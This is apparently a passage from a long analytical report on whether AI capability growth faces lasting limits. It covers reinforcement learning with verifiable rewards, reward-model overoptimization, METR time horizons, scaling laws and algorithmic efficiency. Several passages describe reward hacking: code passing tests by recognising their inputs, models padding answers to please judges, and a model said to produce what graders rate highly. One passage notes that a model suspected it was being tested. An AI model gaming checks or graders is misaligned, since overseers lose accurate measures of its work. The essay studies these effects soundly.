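If models do badly at tasks such as tracing because they encode a picture once and then reason in words, more training should help little, and unaided scores should stay low until developers change the design. Results up to July 2026 fit this prediction well. All the leading models failed at ActiveVision, more reasoning didn't help, and reinforcement learning left the small Qwen model no better at tracking. GPT-6 Astra's 84% on line tracing counts against it, unless OpenAI changed how the model processes pictures, which outsiders can't check. Even if the limit exists, it would apply only to this design. Developers can build models that request a closer view of part of a picture while they reason, and systems that can run Python already do something similar.

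Training data would explain why the models' abilities are so uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on telling apart similar items in a grid but 27.5% on counting, although the same network processes the pictures in both tasks. If captions and web pages rarely require exact counts or paths, training gives models little practice at either. The elephant-skin experiment is a clear precedent. If this explanation is right, each weakness should shrink once developers train for it, and new tests should keep finding others that nobody has trained for yet. Developers would face a long and possibly expensive series of repairs, but no ceiling. The main evidence against this explanation is the failed attempt to improve tracking, but that attempt used a small model and 1,400 puzzles.

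The test setup accounts for a large part of some gaps between people and models. People taking these tests can move their eyes and often zoom in, while a model without tools gets one encoding of the image. BabyVision scores rose by up to 30 points when models could use Python. But the setup can't be the whole explanation, because on ActiveVision the best agent still missed half of the pictures that people found easy.

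Line-tracing scores rose quickly, so the models' weakness there most likely came mainly from their training, though their design probably also makes the skill harder to learn than it is for people. The cause is less clear for counting, because every model's scores remained low. A good experiment would be to train a large model on millions of computer-generated, crowded pictures with exact counts, and then test it without tools on real photographs. If it still fell further behind people as the number of objects grew, the case for a limit in the design would be much stronger.

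## Problems without a checkable answer

A program that draws a crowded picture can record how many objects it drew, so developers can produce millions of counting exercises with answers. They can't do the same for wedding speeches, business plans or research ideas. Some critics expect AI to stay weak at such fuzzy problems, because the training behind its recent gains in mathematics and programming relies on checking answers automatically.

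### Two requests

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon listed six conditions for a well-structured problem. The table applies them to two invented requests. A programmer wants an agent to change some code until 40 unit tests pass, and a head teacher wants a good study of whether pupils learn more when school starts an hour later.

| Simon's condition | "Make these tests pass" | "Design a good study" |
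|---|---|---|
| A machine can test any proposed solution | Yes, by running the tests | No. Reviewers disagree, and some flaws emerge only years later |
| One can describe the start, the goal and every state in between | Yes, as versions of the code | Not even the goal is clear, since "learning" could mean grades, test scores or curiosity |
| One can describe every possible move | Yes, as edits to files | No. Somebody may think of a new method halfway through |
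| One can express all relevant knowledge in these terms | Mostly | No. It includes how tired teenagers behave and what parents will accept |
| The description predicts the real world with complete accuracy | Hardly matters, because one can run the code | No. Pupils may go to bed later because school starts later |
| All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search | Usually | No |

Simon thought that almost no real problem meets all six conditions. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but finding it takes far too much computation, so a program picks the move with the highest approximate score, which may still lose the game. He thought designing a house falls much further short of the conditions. An architect can consider domes, camel hides or ice, and can't tell from even a careful model of the building that the roof will leak.

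He concluded that there is no real boundary between the two kinds of problem, and no reason to think that AI needs new kinds of method for ill-structured ones. Most problems start out ill structured and become well structured as somebody prepares them for a solver.

### Who prepares the problem?

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do the hard part of solving a problem before a model starts. They choose the problem, the training data, the network's layout, the measure of success and the prompt. In his account, the model only adjusts its parameters by gradient descent. He mentions a study that compared a language model with doctors at diagnosis. The researchers spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors who could use a model wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference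 in results to the people who wrote the prompts.

Roitblat also thinks current models are incapable of insight. His example is a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. One could try millions of arrangements, or notice that each domino covers one black and one red square and that both missing corners were red, so the answer is no. Roitblat says that models can repeat such solutions when people have published them but can't find new ones. That claim now looks wrong, given the new construction in the 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But mathematicians had already stated that problem exactly, so the proof doesn't affect his main point.

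Simon had also responded to the main point, that all the real work lies in preparing a problem. If that were so, he argued, a second problem of the same type would pose no difficulty, because the preparation would already be done. He still granted that much of the effort goes into preparation.

Roitblat's list also mixes two kinds of contribution. People design a network's layers once, and the design then serves for millions of problems, much as evolution equipped people with a brain. But somebody must choose and state each problem, and AI now does part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI that develops its own successors, describes an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, identified the debugging option that caused the crash,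 reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours; a person would normally have needed two or three days.

People still prepare the work for AI systems, but at a higher level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a company system that works like a research intern, carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic likewise says that its people no longer need to supply the method but still supply the goal.

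### Why some answers are hard to check

Sometimes the goal is unclear. A client asks for a "welcoming" house but can't say what that means until she sees drawings. The right questions often clarify such a goal, and an AI system can ask questions.

Sometimes people disagree about which standard to apply. One judge of a literary prize values plot and another style, and rereading the novel won't settle their disagreement. A developer who wants to train a model on such judgements has to choose whose taste counts. Some of this uncertainty may be impossible to remove, as in Majumdar's bakery, where no fact settled the colour of the icing.

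In other cases, everyone agrees on the standard but has to wait to find out whether it was met. It may take ten years to learn whether a research programme was worth starting, and luck affects the outcome. Training methods that need a hundred thousand outcomes can't wait that long, so they have to use somebody's predictions instead, and those may be wrong.

The head teacher's study has all of these difficulties, but the crashed training jobs had none of them, even though Anthropic uses them as an example of an open-ended task. Nobody knew at the start where the fault was, but anyone could confirm that the jobs had stopped crashing.

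### How training with automatic checks works

When a program can check an answer, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, one round goes roughly like this.

1. The developer picks a problem with an automatic check, such as an equation with a known solution.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
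3. The check gives each attempt a reward, 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group. Its advantage is (reward − average) / standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in the others less probable.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight, so this method works best on problems the model already solves occasionally.

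Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers quickly. With 10,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, a developer has 160,000 answers to check. At one second each, a thousand processors can check them all in under three minutes. If the task were to design a study, and an expert took half an hour to read each design, checking the same number would take about 40 working years.

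Even an automatic check is reliable only if it is well designed. A program can pass 40 unit tests by recognising the 40 inputs and printing the expected outputs. The final answer to an equation can also be right by luck.

### New abilities or better odds?

Since the method rewards what a model already does occasionally, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

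Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each 5% of the time before training. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its score rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from over 99% to 50% with a hundred. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had many. The original models could already solve nearly everything that the trained models could. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did add abilities.

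One reply is that the original models often reached correct answers by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on competition mathematics, however many attempts both had. They needed another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on an imperfect judge.

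Another reply is that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model had failed at every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest.

Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to describe short training on narrow tasks rather than a law. It also matters less in practice than one might think, because an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless on a fuzzy problem, where there is no check to pick out the one good solution. A user would mostly want the ability to appear more often.

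### Substitutes for the check

Developers have several ways to get a score where no program can supply one. The oldest is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts it so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

matches the choices people made. If answer A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. With a lead of three points it is 95%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person ever reads.

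A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes for a particular task. For a wedding speech, the criteria might be that it lasts under five minutes, mentions both partners and leaves out past relationships. A language model then checks the speech against each criterion and adds up the points. Writing a rubric is the preparation Simon described, done one task at a time. It helps only as far as the criteria cover what matters, because a speech can meet all of them and still be dull.

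Developers can also ask a language model for an overall verdict without giving it a list. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the models tested as judges tended to favour longer answers and could be swayed by the order of the answers, and some seemed to favour their own answers.

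### Overfitting to a judge

If a judge gives long answers higher scores, a model trained on those scores learns to pad its answers, along with anything else that raises the score. The same bias does little harm when the judge is only used to compare two finished chatbots.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human verdicts on every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against one of the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's own score kept rising.

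In the simplest form of optimisation, the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the judge likes best. The gain in gold score then follows

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where

- d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard distance between distributions, which here equals ln n − (n − 1)/n;
- α is how fast the gold score improves at the start;
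- β is how fast the judge's errors eat into the improvement.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.90, and keeping the best of 100 raises it by 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with around 1,400 answers. With a million, it drops to 1.02 because the search turns up answers that the judge overrates. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve, d × (α − β × ln d).

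A model trained on a learned judge's scores fits the quirks of that judge, much as an overfitted model fits the quirks of its training examples. New questions usually expose overfitting, but they would not reveal this problem if the same judge scores the answers. There is also a distribution shift, because the judge learned from ordinary answers and now has to score very unusual ones.

A newer result suggests that removing the separate judge doesn't help. Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality also rises and then falls under these methods, often before the model has gone through the data once.

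Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one blogger's impression, and he doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model, but it is the kind of fault one would expect from training against an imperfect judge.

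For any fixed judge, the peak of Gao's curve is a strict ceiling, because optimising past it makes the answers worse. But the peak's height is α²/4β, so a judge with the same α and half the β has a peak twice as high. Gao and colleagues got higher peaks by using larger reward models and more comparisons, and developers can also collect new verdicts on the strange answers that the old judge scored too highly. Capability at fuzzy tasks would stop growing only if judges stopped improving.

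### Do the two kinds of skill rise together?

Anthropic's essay takes the optimistic side, saying that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve so far, including those that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks Anthropic staff give it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff don't fully agree about code quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June. The essay adds that explaining jokes and working out what other people believe also once looked like special difficulties, and models learned to do both.

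The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI abilities that can't be checked automatically to level off at a lower level than those that can. Martín Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that reinforcement learning does not generalise at all. If he is right, a model could practise proofs for years without getting better at designing studies.

Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence against Ord than they look. A Claude model decided whether each session had succeeded, so the 76% may include work that only a Claude model would approve of. If the task resembled the crashed training jobs, it was open-ended at the start but its result was easy to check, and Ord's prediction doesn't cover such tasks. A curve that will flatten later can also look the same as one that will keep rising. Anthropic admits this and says that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent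 one might not come from scaling at all, but it considers a stall unlikely.

Casado's claim is easier to test in principle, since he predicts no transfer at all. A developer could train a model only on checkable tasks and see whether its essays improve. But companies also train models on fuzzy tasks, using rubrics and model judges to grade the answers. When a released model gets better at these tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the skill carried over from mathematics or came from training on them directly.

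### Code that passes and code that people accept

Both automatic tests and human reviewers can check the same piece of software. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, used real requests from large open-source projects to compare the two kinds of check (*Research Update*, 2025). Its staff read every request to make sure that an agent could fulfil it without private knowledge, then gave 18 of them to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to add to the project as it stood. It lacked tests of its own or proper documentation, or broke the project's conventions. Even the code that passed would have needed roughly half an hour of human work before it could be added.

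That model is old now, and if Anthropic's staff are right about code quality, much of this gap has closed. The result still shows how far a check can overstate quality. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the broader point that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score.

The time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the newest version of the measure, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation.

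Kinniment and colleagues also added tasks that are hard to score, and models are improving at those too, from a lower level. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess, and in another they scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. The improvement is some evidence against Casado's view, though both Ord and Anthropic would expect the lower level at this stage.

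Data from inside the companies suggest a larger gap. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). METR's figure for a similar success rate is 27 hours, about nine times as long. Using a stricter success rate of 80%, Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. He estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but his estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the gap to vanish.

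The lack of a checkable answer can't explain all of this gap. In OpenAI's data, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model), even though programming is supposed to be checkable. Size, unfamiliar code and missing context seem to matter too.

Companies also train most on what they can check. Agents do better on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, than on METR's older tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR as suggesting that this is because MirrorCode has precise specifications that a program can check, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. If training on similar tasks is the main reason, part of the weakness at fuzzy tasks reflects where developers have focused their effort so far, and it should shrink as they work more on rubrics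 and better judges.

### Research with a score and without one

AI research contains both kinds of task, and Anthropic's essay reports tests of each. In a project from April 2026, agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which may be another case of fitting the score.

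Speed is an even clearer target. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

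Anthropic concedes that Claude's judgement in choosing goals is still far behind people's. It thinks people are better, for now, at picking important problems, telling reliable results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach.

One of Anthropic's own tests had more favourable results. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step from the same point. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. These results suggest that models are getting better at small decisions whose results emerge within hours. They don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when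 the researchers had chosen badly.

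## Whether scale removes the weaknesses

Most of the weaknesses described so far have shrunk from one generation of models to the next. But developers changed several things at once between generations, so these improvements don't settle whether scaling leaves the root of the faults in place (premise 3). Scaling laws help because they estimate what more computation achieves when everything else stays the same.

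### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law for computation usually has the form

loss = E + A / Cᵃ

where

- the loss is the model's average loss per token on fresh text after pretraining;
- C is the computation used for training, counted in arithmetic operations;
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation;
- A sets how far above the floor a model of a given size starts;
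- a is the exponent, which determines how fast the loss approaches the floor.

The floor exists mainly because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain how "We've decided to call the baby" will continue, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The rest, A / Cᵃ, is the reducible loss.

To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply the computation by 2^(1/a). That is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times as much, if a is 0.1, and 2²⁰, or about a million times as much, if a is 0.05. For a training run that costs $100 million, a thousand times as much computation at the same price would cost $100 billion, and a million times as much would cost $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual output.

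Under the formula, more computation always reduces the loss. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction, about 21% if the exponent a is 0.1 and 11% if it is 0.05. But with exponents this small, developers would run out of money long before they reached the irreducible loss.

### Why loss is not capability

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. In a mathematical solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token may decide whether the argument works. If a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045. The larger model finds the decisive step 90 times as often, but the improvement would barely show on a chart of the loss. A model can also lower its loss without getting better at mathematics, for example by learning to predict the standard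 legal text at the bottom of web pages.

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, makes this point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of his company's models and proposed that AI companies use loss to decide when to slow down.

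*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article about Kaplan's essay, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

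GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, has a lower loss and a lower score than both of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

How well loss tracks ability also depends on the text used to measure it. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that loss on text like the training data stopped tracking benchmark scores when they compared models trained on different data. They then had language models write new texts around the concepts behind 16 benchmarks, and treated these texts as out of distribution. Loss on the new texts tracked ability in six areas, including mathematics and programming, across many open models. It also fell along a regular scaling curve as the team trained larger models.

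This is some evidence that more computation also improves prediction beyond the training distribution. But the largest model in that experiment used only 324 million parameters per token, and web pages rewritten by a language model are far less unusual than the outliers that worry Marcus.

### How better algorithms change the sum

A scaling law describes one recipe for training, and developers keep changing the recipe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers measure this. With a better recipe, a developer needs less computation for the same ability, or gets more ability from the same computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts better filtering of training data as this kind of progress, along with changes to the network itself. In the formula, an efficiency factor G multiplies the computation:

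loss = E + A / (G × C)ᵃ

To estimate how fast G grows, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b

where k measures how much computation helps and b measures the quality of the recipe. Meta trained each family of its Llama models with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family reveal k, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Put differently, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

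The table applies this estimate to the earlier example. It shows how many years it would take to halve the reducible loss, assuming an invented growth rate for computation.

| What grows | Years if a = 0.1 | Years if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation only, doubling every year | 10 | 20 |
| Efficiency only, sixfold every year | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Both | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Better algorithms would therefore make what is now impossibly expensive affordable after several years. The calculation is a rough illustration, because Ho and colleagues measured efficiency with benchmarks rather than loss. Their estimate is also very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

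Other studies don't settle the rate either. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the best-known earlier study of language models estimated a factor of about 3 a year, while models from 2023 to 2025 suggest 16 to 60. This higher estimate measures how quickly developers can match an ability that another model already has. A reader of the paper's LessWrong copy objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient training methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge improvement. Even threefold growth a year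 would multiply efficiency by a thousand in a little over six years.

### Worm snakes and eggnog

A falling average error doesn't show which cases a model still gets wrong. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied this with 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. They listed 4,029 concepts that appear in common tests, such as goldfish and brushing teeth. For each concept, they counted the training examples where the caption mentioned it and a separate program detected it in the picture.

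Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time the number of training examples was multiplied by a given factor. Suppose a model recognises 30% of pictures of a thing it has seen 100 times, and each tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points. It would then need 10 million examples to reach 80%. Most things are far rarer than that, and more than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the training data relative to its size.

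Udandarao and colleagues checked whether models did better on common concepts only because the training data contained near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a training set of 200 million, and the pattern remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a different mix of concepts. The researchers then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the worm snake. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points.

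Marcus concludes from this study that the demand for data will eventually exceed the supply, and that AGI therefore needs a different approach. But one result from the same test counts against his conclusion. Among the larger models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.58 additional points on the rare concepts, so larger models were catching up on the cases where scaling is supposed to fail.

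The pattern also comes from comparing different concepts within one model, so it can't show how many pictures of worm snakes a better model would need. The 2024 experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggests such a model might need fewer, because training CLIP on more photographs made each drawing more useful. Outsiders can't easily repeat the count of concepts for today's leading models, because companies rarely publish their training data.

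Collecting more examples or looking things up helps only with cases that somebody recognises as unusual. A driverless car that mistakes a closed road for an open one won't look anything up. So the study supports Marcus's claim that outliers will persist, but it doesn't identify a level at which performance stops rising.

### Three things to scale

Until 2024, scaling mostly meant larger pretraining runs. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and let trained models reason for longer before they answer, which uses more computation.

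Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning. Progress still sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

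Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI measured this loss on a small set of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Anthropic's figures make this less likely, because its loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.225 for a model it was using internally in November. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining is still improving.

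According to 凤凰网, METR found that OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but that capability growth, as measured by the Epoch index, didn't speed up nearly as much.

The next table combines these results with the experiments in earlier sections.

| What developers scale | What it has improved | Where it has done little |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of text, knowledge of rare things, and recognition of new styles of picture when the data include them | ARC-AGI puzzles, for models that answer without reasoning; drawings, for models trained only on photographs |
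| Reinforcement learning | Reliability in mathematics and programming, and some tasks that the original model never solved | Following lines, in a small open model |
| Computation at run time | Problems with many steps, and unfamiliar puzzles and games | ActiveVision, where GPT-5.5 went from 2.4% to 10.6% while the cost rose almost a hundredfold |

The rows partly depend on one another. Longer reasoning helps mainly in models that have learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which works best on problem​s that a model already solves occasionally. Better pretraining increases the number of such problems. Pachocki goes further and argues that the other methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

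If they are right, OpenAI spent the three years in which its models' loss did not fall learning to get more out of models it could already build. Such gains might have run out eventually. But loss fell in 2026, so developers can now apply the same methods to better pretrained models.

### When bigger was worse

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find such tasks, awarded prizes to eleven entries. In one winning task, a model must finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models have memorised the saying better, so they are more likely to write the usual ending instead.

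Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tried the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Only four still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell at first and then rose again as the models grew. In their explanation, a medium-sized model can detect the familiar pattern that leads it to the wrong answer, but only a larger one can disregard it. A decline over one range of model sizes is therefore weak evidence of a permanent fault. The "Scaling Law Paradox" in *KidVis* calls for the same caution, since GPT-6 Astra later did well at following lines.

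Too much reinforcement learning can also do harm, for example by teaching a model to please an imperfect judge. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan warns that a mistake in even one reward can teach a model to chase scores, and that more intense training strengthens the effect.

Larger pretraining runs, by contrast, seem to improve generalisation. Kaplan compared four Claude models whose later training took place at about the same time. An automated audit scored how often they behaved in ways Anthropic had trained them to avoid. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. He thinks that stronger pretrained models generalise better from what they learn about good behaviour. If so, scale reduced a weakness in generalisation itself, contrary to premise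 3. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

### Two readings of 2026

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in November 2026. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that new, high-quality data is now scarce and that computation for the leading models costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase.

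The AI100 panel does not predict that progress will stop. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should be as surprising as the previous five if the current pace continues. The panel also has reason to be modest about forecasts. In 2021, insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge.

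A month later, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capability. As 凤凰网 reports, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world when they appeared, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Many outsiders had assumed the models took much more computation. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ a year earlier and 3.6 × 10²⁷ two years earlier.

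The two accounts are compatible. The panel describes a shortage of inputs, and Kaplan describes companies that get much more out of the inputs they have. The shortage may partly explain these gains, since developers who can't easily buy more data or computation have a strong incentive to use both more efficiently. The accounts are hardest to reconcile on pretraining, because the recent fall in loss doesn't fit easily with "running out of road". Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computation used for each model, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better training recipes.

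Computation remains important even as algorithms improve. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Some algorithmic improvements also bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which a network uses only some of its parameters for each token. In Davidson's invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If many algorithms are like this, part of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms depended on growing computation, and progress would slow if that growth stopped. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether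 efficiency gains vary with scale, so they assumed that the gains are the same at every scale.

Premise 3 is therefore mostly right about making models larger and training them on more of the same data. Errors then shrink slowly, and those on rare or unfamiliar cases may remain large. Without new methods, OpenAI would have made little progress during three years of nearly constant pretraining loss. But the premise covers every kind of computation, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have greatly reduced weaknesses that remained after pretraining, especially on unfamiliar puzzles.

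If critics count those methods as changes of recipe, their premise applies only to a recipe that the leading companies no longer use. To defend the premise for current systems, they would need a weakness that persists while developers scale all three kinds of computation and improve their algorithms. Difficulty counting objects in crowded pictures may be one, but nobody outside the companies knows how hard they have tried to fix this weakness.

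## Whether a lasting weakness would stop capability growth

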